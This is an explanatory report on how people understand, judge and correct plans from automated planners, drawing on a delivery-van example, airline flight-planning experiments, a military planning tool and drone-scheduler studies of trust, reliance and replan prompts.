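# How people understand, trust and correct plans made by automated planners

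## What a planner produces and what its user has to judge

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and a goal, then works out which actions lead from the situation to the goal, and in what order. Its output is a plan, though people usually call it a schedule when the main question is when each activity happens and with what resources. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) lists electricity grids, air traffic control, mining and underwater robots among the fields that had adopted planners.

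In most such places, someone who did not write the planner has to decide what to do with its output. That person sees a list of steps with times. The list leaves out the alternatives the program tried and dropped, and usually the assumptions it started from, so a bad plan can look just like a good one.

### A van and three deliveries

Suppose a van at a depot at 8:00 has to deliver one parcel each to a café, a pharmacy and a school, then return to the depot. The café takes parcels all morning, the pharmacy opens at 9:00, and the school closes its gate to deliveries at 9:00. Unloading takes 10 minutes at each stop. The depot is a 10-minute drive from the café and a 20-minute drive from both the pharmacy and the school. The café is 15 minutes from the pharmacy and 25 from the school, and the pharmacy and school are 10 minutes apart.

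A planner works from a planning model, a written description of all this. The model lists the possible actions: driving, waiting and unloading. Each action has conditions and effects. To unload at the pharmacy, the van must be there with the parcel on board, and the pharmacy must be open. After unloading, the parcel is at the pharmacy and ten minutes have passed. Driving has a cost, say one point per minute. The model also includes the starting state and the goals, which here are three delivered parcels and a van at the depot. The opening times are hard constraints, which a plan must meet. A plan should meet a soft constraint if possible, and breaking one adds to the plan's cost.

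PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for writing planning models. Drew McDermott released it in 1998 (Fox and Long 2011, *PDDL2.1*). A PDDL model consists of a domain description, which lists the kinds of action with their conditions and effects, and a problem description, which lists the particular objects, the starting state, the goals and, optionally, a measure for comparing plans. A model can easily include opening times, such as those of a shop that opens at 9 and closes at 20 whatever the planner does, an example from the language page of IPC-4, the fourth International Planning Competition.

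The program searches for a plan by starting from the state at 8:00, listing the actions whose conditions hold there, and working out the state each would produce. It repeats this from every new state, building a tree of possibilities. Suppose it tries the customers in alphabetical order. After the café it tries the pharmacy, where the van arrives at 8:35, waits until 9:00 and unloads until 9:10. The van then reaches the school at 9:20, after the gate has closed. The program backs up and tries the school straight after the café. The van now reaches the school at 8:45, the pharmacy at 9:05 and home at 9:35. This plan is valid because it reaches every goal and breaks no hard constraint. A program that only has to find a valid plan can stop here.

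An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost according to the planning model, and finding one takes more work. The program can discard both orders that start with the pharmacy without working them out, because the van cannot leave there before 9:10. That leaves the two orders that start with the school, one of which needs only 55 minutes of driving. There are no other orders to try, so 55 minutes is the optimum.

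| Order of stops | Driving (minutes) | Back at depot | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, pharmacy, café | 55 | 9:45 | Yes, with a 20-minute wait at the pharmacy |
| Café, school, pharmacy | 65 | 9:35 | Yes |
| School, café, pharmacy | 80 | 9:50 | Yes |
| Café, pharmacy, school | 55 | – | No, reaches the school at 9:20 |
| Pharmacy, school, café | 65 | – | No, reaches the school at 9:20 |
| Pharmacy, café, school | 80 | – | No, reaches the school at 10:00 |

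Three customers can be served in six different orders, ten in 3,628,800, and fifteen in more than a trillion, so practical planners rely on estimates of which branches look promising and often stop before they have ruled out a better plan. Borgo and colleagues write that nobody can expect optimal plans once a model includes times and real numbers, and conclude that a person who knows the field may well improve on the planner's proposal.

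"Optimal" also has no meaning without a stated measure. The order with the least driving time brings the van home at 9:45, while the order that takes ten more minutes of driving brings it home at 9:35. Fox and Long note that the same start and the same goals can have very different optimal plans under different measures. They add that a planner cannot minimise a quantity that the model does not count. In their example, a truck and a car drive between European cities, and the actions record fuel use but not distance. A planner can therefore minimise fuel, but it cannot minimise distance until somebody rewrites the actions.

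### How a plan can be bad

A plan can break the planner's own rules. For example, the order café, pharmacy, school has the van unloading at a closed gate. A planner that works properly should never produce such a plan, but a person who edits a valid plan can easily create one, and so can a language model that writes a plan as text. Software can catch this fault by applying the plan's actions in order from the model's starting state. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) defines what the software must check. Every action's conditions must hold when it starts, any condition that has to last must hold throughout, actions at the same instant must not interfere with each other, and the goals must hold at the end. The paper provides a program that checks plans against this definition and a formal proof that the program does so correctly. A person with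 a timetable could check the van's plan by hand, but could hardly do the same for a plan with four hundred steps.

The order school, pharmacy, café passes that test. Suppose the council has dug up the road between the school and the pharmacy, and the detour past the café takes 40 minutes. The model still lists that drive as 10 minutes. In the real town, the "optimal" plan takes 85 minutes of driving, and the valid order that the model ranked last, at 80 minutes, is now the best. No check against the model can reveal this, because the model is wrong about the world. A driver who came that way yesterday or anyone with traffic news can notice it. Failures in situations that the planning model leaves out are called brittleness. Fox and Long accept that some exposure to them is unavoidable, since any model of a physical system simplifies.

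A plan can also be valid and rest on a correct model, yet still not be what the person wants. The van's owner needs it back by 9:40 for another job, but nobody put that in the model, so the planner returns the route that ends at 9:45. The driver has no reason to object. Only the owner, or someone who knows the owner's business, can see the problem. In a similar case from Borgo and colleagues, two packages have to go to two places, and the planner sends two trucks, which finish after 62 units of time. The user would rather keep one truck in reserve and finish after 104.

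The owner could put the wish into the model. As a hard constraint, "back by 9:40" leaves only the order café, school, pharmacy. As a soft constraint with a penalty of 20 points for lateness, it brings the 55-minute route's total to 75, so the planner chooses the 65-minute route. With a penalty of 5, the total is only 60, so the planner chooses the 55-minute route and the van comes home late again. Somebody has to pick the penalty, and people who can say at once which of two plans they prefer may have no idea what number expresses that preference.

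### What the user has to do

Someone who receives the van's plan may have four jobs. *Understanding* the plan means being able to explain what will happen and why the steps are in this order, for instance that the school comes early because its gate closes at 9:00. *Judging* it means deciding whether it is good enough to carry out. *Finding the fault* means locating the step, or the assumption behind the step, that makes the plan bad. *Repairing* it means changing the plan or the model to remove the fault without causing another.

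Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. The driver who knows about the roadworks can find the fault without knowing how the planner searches. A manager may reject a bad plan on a hunch but not know how to repair it. An attempted repair can also make a good plan worse. Suppose a person sees that the optimal route has the van waiting outside the pharmacy for 20 minutes, takes this for a mistake, and swaps the last two stops. This removes the wait but increases the driving from 55 minutes to 80, so the van gets home at 9:50 instead of 9:45. The person's mental model, meaning what they believe about the task and about how the planner works, treated waiting as waste, while the planning model did not penalize it.

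Hardly any of these users are experts in the planner, but they differ widely in what else they know. An airline pilot knows flying but may know nothing about the program that chose the route. A van driver or a warehouse worker knows the streets or the shelves, often more accurately than the planning model represents them. A volunteer in an experiment, or a member of the public booking a trip, may know neither the field nor the program, and can check the plan only against what the screen shows. The pilot and the driver would probably notice that the model is wrong much more often than the volunteer would.

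Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems, and 20 of them had novices as participants. This limits what we can conclude about professionals. In a 1996 experiment by Riley, pilots, who work with automation every day, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, so we can't assume that expertise in a field makes people more suspicious of automation.

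### Trust and reliance

Riley's comparison involves two quantities, trust and reliance, and much confusion in this field comes from measuring one and reporting the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which for a plan means accepting, changing or rejecting it. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A driver may trust the planner but not use it because entering the addresses takes more time than the trip justifies. Another may think poorly of the planner but follow every route because the employer checks.

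Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions, and the two measures are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. If a display raises trust scores, that is therefore only weak evidence of what people will do with a plan, and no evidence that they will make the right decision about it.

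A user's trust in a planner should match the planner's real ability. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they describe failures in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. With plans, over-reliance means accepting bad ones, and under-reliance means rejecting good ones or spoiling them with changes.

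Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows the separate parts of a system and the system's changes from moment to moment. A driver who believes the planner's opening times but doubts its driving times during roadworks has specific trust. A driver who has learned only that the planner is right four times out of five has an accurate overall opinion of it but can't tell which plans are wrong. So for someone who has to decide on one plan at a time, calibrated trust should mean trust that is high when the plan is good and low when it is bad.

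### One hundred plans

If 20 of 100 plans are faulty, a person who accepts all 100 judges 80 correctly. A second person reads each plan, rejects 12 of the 20 faulty ones and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 80 good ones, and so judges 12 + 72 = 84 correctly. The second person's total score is only slightly higher, at 84 percent against 80, but that person accepts 8 faulty plans while the first accepts 20.

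To show what else the total can hide, the table adds someone who rejects only the four most glaring failures and someone who rejects every fifth plan without reading it. The second person's results are what this method would give on average.

| What the person does | Good plans accepted (of 80) | Faulty plans rejected (of 20) | Correct judgements | Faulty plans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
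| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Reads each plan | 72 | 12 | 84 | 8 |
| Rejects only glaring failures | 80 | 4 | 84 | 16 |
| Rejects every fifth plan unread | 64 | 4 | 68 | 16 |

Two people score 84, even though one of them accepts twice as many faulty plans as the other. Counting how often people agree with the planner is no more informative, because the careful reader and the person who reads nothing both accept 80 plans out of 100. In their review, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because these measures do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

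The total also depends on how many bad plans the experimenter put in. The careful reader accepts 90 percent of good plans and rejects 60 percent of faulty ones. If 5 of 100 plans are faulty, this reader's expected score is 85.5 + 3 = 88.5, while someone who accepts everything scores 95. If 50 are faulty, the reader's expected score is 75 and the other person scores 50. A researcher would conclude from the first set of plans that checking does harm and from the second that it helps a great deal, even though the reader's skill is the same in both.

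Reporting separate figures for good and bad plans avoids most of this problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also has people answer a question before they see a language model's advice, then answer again afterward. It reports how often people take correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. The first answer is needed to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the model followed its advice or already had the same answer.

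In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people whether they trusted plans that a language model had written for six everyday tasks. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants got credit for trusting a high-quality plan and for not trusting any other. Their scores averaged about 0.50, which is about what guessing would produce. But the average for each task ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 where the plan was correct and from 0.03 to 0.27 where it was flawed. Participants were saying they trusted nearly every plan, which also produces an average of about 0.50 when half the plans are flawed.

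An overall improvement can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice rather than of plans. Adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the advice, but the experiment found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

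Whether careful reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with accepting every plan, the careful reader stops 12 faulty plans and rejects 8 good ones. Leaving aside the time spent reading, this is better if accepting a faulty plan does more than two thirds as much harm as rejecting a good one. For the van, a faulty plan may mean that the driver finds a locked gate and has to return with the parcel the next day, while rejecting a good plan means a few minutes of planning the round by hand. Where the plan is the only way to meet a deadline, rejecting a good one can do more harm than accepting a faulty one.

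## Airline pilots and dispatchers shown a computer's route

Airliners rarely fly exactly the route planned before take-off, because storms grow, winds shift and airports close. When the route has to change, the crew must agree on a new one with air traffic control and the airline's dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how a program that helps find a new route affects pilots' decisions. Thirty airline pilots worked through the same four weather problems. Ten could only draw routes themselves, ten could also ask the program for one, and ten received one without asking. The researchers chose the third problem because the program suggested a bad route for it.

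### One tool in three versions

The tool, called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. The left screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, up to four routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour later. The right screen listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared the routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel.

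In the sketching version, a pilot built a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airways connect, and the program worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the times. The request version added a short form on which the pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept. The program then returned the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both functions and also put a new route on the map as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It computed that route with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation. Under the instructions, these pilots could take either route or develop their own.

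All three versions gave access to the same weather data. But the program's planning model treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route that only just missed a forecast storm as having no storm on it.

The pilots were volunteers from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session took three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked. The amount and type of their flying experience made no apparent difference to the results. All the pilots worked through the four problems in the same order, so the automatic group had already seen two good suggestions when the bad one came. Their response to it may partly reflect trust built up earlier in the session, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the display.

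### Two storms and two good suggestions

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook met a solid line of thunderstorms reaching 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. All 30 pilots went around the northern end. The program's route turned back toward the destination early, close to the forecast edge of the storm. Nine of ten pilots in the request version and nine of ten in the automatic version took that route. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, while six stayed farther north. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p < 0.004), but none of these routes was a mistake.

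The recordings show that the sketchers examined the route near the storm more closely than most of the other pilots did. A sketcher working east reached a fix where he had to choose between turning south toward the destination and continuing north of the storm. He zoomed in on that part of the map to decide, and could see that the southward leg passed close to the forecast storm. Sketchers who continued north talked about what would happen if the weather moved farther north than predicted. Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other two groups looked at the computed route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the storm, and accepted it without examining that fix. One of them checked the arrival time and fuel, found that the flight was shorter and left plenty of fuel in reserve, and selected the route. Nothing he said suggests that he considered whether the forecast might be wrong. Half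 of the automatic group never displayed the airways.

Drawing the route leg by leg therefore made pilots take a small decision at the one place where the forecast mattered. When the program computed the route, it made that decision for them. Layton and colleagues had broadly expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty in the weather. They had not foreseen this effect in Case 1, and they admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty there much as the pilots in the automatic version did.

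Drawing also led some sketchers to waste fuel. In Case 1, two of them left the original route too late. The problem was clearer in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with a line of storms in the way. The southern storm cell looked smaller on the map, but a detour to the south ran into headwinds, while one to the north had tailwinds. Four of ten sketchers went south, which took about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes. Three sketchers never opened the wind display.

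In the request version, only three of the ten pilots looked at the winds, but nine went north. The program had suggested that side, and its fuel and time figures included the wind even if the pilot hadn't thought of it. All ten pilots in the automatic version also went north. The computed route helped in a search like this one, with very many possible paths and one consideration that people easily forget.

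### A forecast taken as fact

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the program suggested a route to the east. The route ran between two large, severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense cell. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two cells could have grown together around the aircraft.

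If a pilot changed two menu settings to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the program suggested a route to the west, which the researchers considered much better. The strictest limits, which the automatic version used by default, produced the more dangerous route, because the program ruled out mild turbulence but treated a narrow gap between severe storms as clear air.

This is a clear case of brittleness. The eastern route broke no constraint in the planning model, but the model did not account for the possibility that the storms would move before the aircraft arrived. Every pilot in the study knew from experience that this could happen. One sketcher, three pilots in the request version and four in the automatic version chose the eastern route.

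### Why "over-reliance" explains little

Layton and colleagues call over-reliance a shallow label for what they observed. Their counts of how many pilots worked out routes on both sides of the weather are evidence against the obvious reading that pilots in the automatic version trusted the program too much and stopped thinking.

| Pilots (of 10) who worked out routes on both sides of the weather | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
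|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2, Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3, Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4, Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic version explored both sides, more than in either other group. Four of the ten accepted the bad eastern route, so at least three of those four had also looked at a western one. The count may slightly overstate how much the automatic group explored, because these pilots began with one route already on the map and had to produce only one more, while pilots who sketched their own routes had to draw two.

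One pilot's session shows how this could happen. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original one, first by fuel, time and turbulence and then by weather. Next he sketched a western route, but rejected it because the turbulence display predicted moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third. He had no other candidate, so he took the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

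Several others in the automatic version likewise judged the western route by one criterion and dropped it when it failed, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects. They then accepted the eastern route without testing it as hard. Comparing the routes on the turbulence display also favoured the program's suggestion, because the program had built the eastern route to avoid all forecast turbulence. That route's real weakness was how close it came to storms that might move, which a pilot would notice only by asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

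A pilot in the request version handled the same difficulty better. He too received the eastern suggestion first, sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence on it. The pilot in the automatic version had rejected a route because of turbulence, but this pilot kept his and raised the altitude of the turbulent leg. He then spent considerable time on the weather trends and on a second western variant. He chose his first western route, knowing that he might have to change it later.

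The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He picked each leg by looking only at the nearest weather, and each choice took him farther east until he was committed to the gap between the two storm cells. He also looked at the forecast map while planning the first part of the flight, when he should have used the current one. The forecast showed storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado, which probably turned him away from the west, but the current map showed none there. He too said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly preferable.

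A warning not to trust the computer would have helped little with either of the two pilots who took the eastern route. One had questioned the computer's suggestion and tested an alternative, and the other had not been given a suggestion. Both knew enough to recognise the better route once someone asked them to compare the two routes as wholes, but they had not made that comparison while planning.

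### Four against one

The researchers drew strong conclusions from Case 3. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The 1994 paper concludes that a design induced 40 percent of the pilots studied to choose a poor plan.

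The counts don't fully support those sentences. Four of ten pilots chose the eastern route in the automatic version, and one of ten did in the sketching version. If the design made no difference and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen that route with either version, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Pooling the request and automatic versions gives seven of 20 against one of ten, and lowers that probability to about 21 percent. The 1994 paper reports significance tests for the choices in Cases 1 and 2 but none for this one. Since one in ten sketchers chose the eastern route unaided, the design could account for at most 30 of the 40 percentage points in the automatic version.

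The statistical evidence is strongest in Case 1, where the computed route did no harm, and weak in Case 3, where it may have done considerable harm. The recordings help connect the two cases because, in both, pilots who started from a computed route said little or nothing about error in the forecast. In Case 1, that silence accompanied a difference in choices far too large to be due to chance, and the way the pilots used the map plausibly explains the silence. It is reasonable to expect the same habit to lead to worse choices when the forecast matters more, but the recordings cannot show how often it does. A pilot may also consider something without saying it, so silence is only indirect evidence of what he overlooked.

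Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with a second group, 27 airline dispatchers, which makes the claim more credible. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups, 57 people in all. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own work on a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push the person toward a poor decision.

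If nine dispatchers used each version and chose the eastern route at the same rates as the pilots, the combined results would be about eight of 19 against two of 19. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6 percent of the time, which is suggestive but short of the usual 5 percent threshold. The dispatchers also used the same tool in an identical experiment, so adding them could only clarify the effect of a particular bad suggestion. Finding out how often such suggestions mislead professionals in general would require testing more kinds of bad suggestion.

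Cases 2 and 3 together fit a wider pattern, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lumberjack effect and base on a meta-analysis. More automation improves performance and reduces workload when it works as intended, but does more damage when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they defend the effect against Jamieson and Skraaning, who had questioned in 2019 whether it applies in complex real settings. The flight-planning experiment falls between the two positions, since it used experienced professionals and realistic weather but no actual flights.

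### Whether timing matters

The pilots' results give little direct support to the part of the 1997 conclusion about suggestions that come early. Pilots using the request version and those using the automatic version took the computed route equally often in Case 1 (nine times each) and almost equally often in Case 3 (three times and four). If timing made the difference, the request version should have protected pilots better, because they could study the weather before asking. This is not a strict test, because nobody made the pilots wait, and the one who repaired the western route had asked for a suggestion after only a brief look at the weather. The larger contrast is between having a computed route and not having one.

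Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, interpreted the 1997 results as showing that people copied the program's poor solutions less often if they first explored the problem themselves. They tested whether this also held for military planning. Their program, Weasel, helps intelligence analysts work out how an enemy might position its units. The analyst enters assumptions about the enemy's mission, forces and habits, and the program lists every arrangement that fits them and the terrain.

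Eighteen members of the US armed forces, five of them experts with at least six years of experience, worked on three scenarios. In the third scenario Weasel's list was incomplete, because it left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Each person used three methods, one per scenario:

- write a list by hand, then choose between that list and Weasel's
- write a list by hand, then revise it after seeing Weasel's
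- see Weasel's list first, then write one

Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10 and agreed closely. Weasel improved the scores overall, and nearly all the benefit went to the less experienced people. With its help, their lists were no longer significantly worse than the experts'. Average scores did not fall even in the scenario with the incomplete list.

But some people did copy the omission. The paper says three of 18 did so in one sentence and five in the next, and that three of the five were experts. Only one person had made the same omission when working by hand. Four of the five had written their own list before seeing Weasel's, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that delaying Weasel's list did not help.

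That conclusion rests on very few people. Two of the three methods began with a handwritten list, so three or four of any five people would have started that way even if the order made no difference. Working alone first could still have a moderate benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep the missing arrangements. If five is the right count, at least three people included them in a handwritten list, looked at Weasel's list, and then left them out of their final list.

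Hayes and colleagues also point out that Weasel failed by leaving options off a list, while the flight planner failed by proposing a single risky route. They think the second kind of failure may be more dangerous. The way people use the two outputs supports this, since an analyst can keep everything on an incomplete list and add to it, but a pilot has to reject the risky route and find another.

### What designers could change

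In Case 3, some of the people who sketched their own routes needed six attempts to find an acceptable one. One of them found by himself a route that went east around the entire storm area and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route would have taken. Layton and colleagues therefore did not conclude that pilots should go back to drawing every route, and they did not accept the common advice to keep people involved by giving them more of the work.

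The researchers' main proposal is for the program to compute the best route of each class, such as one north and one south of a storm, and display them together. They speculate that a pilot would then have to examine the weather to choose between them, and might ask what happens if the forecast is wrong, as the sketchers did in Case 1. But in Case 3, several pilots using the automatic version had an eastern and a western route to compare and still chose by turbulence alone. Showing two routes may not be enough unless the display also shows how each would fare if the storms moved. The researchers also worry that people may fixate on the routes the program offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of those offered is poor.

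Another proposal is for the program to give a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. It could also withhold such routes. Either change would address the fault in Case 3, but only because the designers now know about it. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot build in protection against situations they have not thought of.

Some of the remedies are more modest. The screen should make it impossible to confuse the forecast with the current weather, since some pilots planned the first legs of a flight from the wrong map. It should also show how the winds affect each route, because some pilots could not read the wind charts. Animating the weather along the whole flight might discourage people from judging a route by a single stretch. Crews and dispatchers could also check each other's routes.

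*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) proposes a more radical starting point, a system that gives no recommendations. According to the paper, a recommendation that pops up in an emergency pushes pilots to reason backward from it. The proposed system instead helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, even when nothing is wrong, so that they can reason forward to a decision. Leg-by-leg drawing did something similar in Case 1. But the system could also bring back the problem seen in Case 2, where pilots without a computed route overlooked the wind. The paper leaves open the possibility of adding recommendations to the continuous support.

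Layton and colleagues would let pilots build their own routes, whatever else the program does, because of Case 4. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a single storm cell near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. The program suggested a northern detour, which was slightly shorter, but pilots normally pass a storm on its upwind side, which here meant going south. The southern detour took three minutes longer and used about 2 percent more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots chose it, including two who had the automatic version, because they thought the extra margin was worth the added time and fuel. The researchers saw no objective way to say which pilots were right.

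## Supervising several drones with a scheduler that proposes new plans

Someone who supervises several drones may receive a new plan every half minute while also identifying targets and answering messages, whereas the pilots had only one flight to plan and could spend minutes comparing two routes. Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a series of simulator experiments on this kind of work to find out how often a scheduler should prompt the operator and whether operators' initial trust affects their performance.

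### The mission and the screen

One person supervised four unmanned vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched an area for hidden targets, followed the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones. Software steered the vehicles, but only the person could label a target as hostile, friendly or unknown, or approve a missile launch. The person also received intelligence reports, changes to the mission's rules and questions through a chat window.

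The scheduler decided which vehicle would do which task and when. It scored each schedule with a formula that reflected the priorities of its tasks, and proposed schedules with higher scores. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves in a kind of auction, so they could keep working if they lost contact with the operator.

Like the flight planner, this scheduler worked from an incomplete model. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) lists weather changes, vehicle failures, unexpected target movements and new objectives among the events that such schedulers handle badly. The simulated vehicles never broke down, so the important gaps were narrower. The operator received new rules by chat and had to act on them. The vehicles also searched short-sightedly and could neglect distant parts of the map, which an operator could correct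 by placing a search task there.

Pressing the "replan" button took the operator from the map to a screen called the Schedule Comparison Tool. It showed three shapes: grey for the current schedule, green for the proposal and blue for a working copy, which started out identical to the proposal. On each shape, a grid showed how much of the area the vehicles would probably search, and bars showed what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule included.

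To see the effect of adding a task that the schedule had left out, the operator dragged it into the middle of the screen. The scheduler then tried to build a schedule that included it, and the blue shape changed to show what the rest of the schedule would lose. Sometimes there were too few vehicles to add the task. The operator could accept the working schedule or cancel and keep the current one.

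Operators could force a task into the schedule in this way, but they could not choose the vehicle. In Clare's 2013 experiment, 35 percent of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles themselves. Clare points out that the scheduler may have been allowing for fuel, speed or equipment that these participants had overlooked. The three shapes compared only totals, so operators could not tell from them why the scheduler had chosen a particular vehicle. The totals also came from the scheduler's own model, so they could not reveal what the model left out. None of these experiments tested a version without the comparison screen, so they don't show how much the screen helped.

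A panel beside the shapes let operators change the weights in the scoring formula. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that designers typically fix the variables and their weights in advance. According to Clare, an earlier experiment showed that letting operators change the formula can improve their awareness of the situation and lower their workload. One participant in 2013 said they trusted the scheduler more after seeing the assignments change with the priorities.

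On average, human guidance improved this system's performance. In Clare's 2013 experiment, 48 people flew two missions each and covered 63.0 percent of the map, compared with 56.2 percent in a baseline mission without human guidance. They beat the baseline in 80 of the 96 missions and did worse in 16. Cummings, How and colleagues report that people guiding planners of this kind improved performance by up to 50 percent, but the average gain can be much smaller. In Clare's experiment, the best mission was 51 percent above the baseline and the average was 12 percent above it.

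### How often to prompt

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested fixed intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds between prompts to replan. At each prompt, the replan button turned green and a sound played to signal that the scheduler had a better plan. Participants could ignore a prompt or replan without one. The scheduler could produce plans within seconds, so the researchers set the intervals to control how much work each person had.

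More frequent prompts to replan raised workload and lowered performance. At least a third of the participants ignored the preset intervals, and people generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before replanning. Those who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly increase their own workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity.

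The evidence that frequent prompts do harm is better than the evidence that ignoring them does, because the researchers set the prompting intervals but the participants chose whether to follow the prompts. Someone may press the button repeatedly because their mission is already going badly. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft, which suggests that the people who ignored prompts may have differed from the others in more than their use of the button.

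In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then let people set the interval between prompts with a dial. Twenty-nine people, 16 of whom had taken part in an earlier experiment with the simulator, each flew three 15-minute missions. The dial started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in varying order. Participants could choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

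| Starting interval | People who changed it (of 29) | Average interval over the mission | Median interval over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 16 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 21 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The averages and medians leave out ten missions in which someone turned the prompts off. In the rest, the starting value strongly affected the final one, partly because many people never changed it. Designers who let users choose how often to be interrupted therefore still make much of that choice when they set the starting value.

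When the dial started at 30 seconds, people found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time than when it started at 45 or 120. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 than at either other value. Neither the average time between actual replans (p = 0.466) nor the share of time people were busy differed detectably among the three starting values. These results don't fit the explanation that frequent prompts made people replan too often and overloaded them.

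Perhaps a prompt interrupts people even when they don't act on it. The workload measure would miss this, since it counted only the time people spent on tasks such as replanning, identifying targets and typing. The missions might also have differed in difficulty. The paper describes them as similar but does not say whether every mission appeared with every starting interval. If one mission always started with the 30-second interval and was slightly harder, that could produce the same result.

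### When checking costs more than the fault

Suppose checking a proposed schedule takes ten seconds. In a 15-minute mission, a person who responds to every prompt then spends 300 seconds checking schedules if prompts come every 30 seconds, 200 if they come every 45, and 70 if they come every 120. At the shortest interval, the person spends a third of the mission checking schedules and can't watch the map or place search tasks during that time.

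Suppose one schedule in ten has a fault and a ten-second look catches half of the faults. If a fault wastes a minute, each look saves three seconds on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 60) but takes ten. Looking saves time overall only if a fault wastes more than 200 seconds. Participants in these experiments typically replanned once or twice a minute, so most schedules were replaced long before 200 seconds had passed. Under these assumptions, accepting schedules without reading them closely would be sensible, even though a questionnaire or video recording might make it look like over-reliance.

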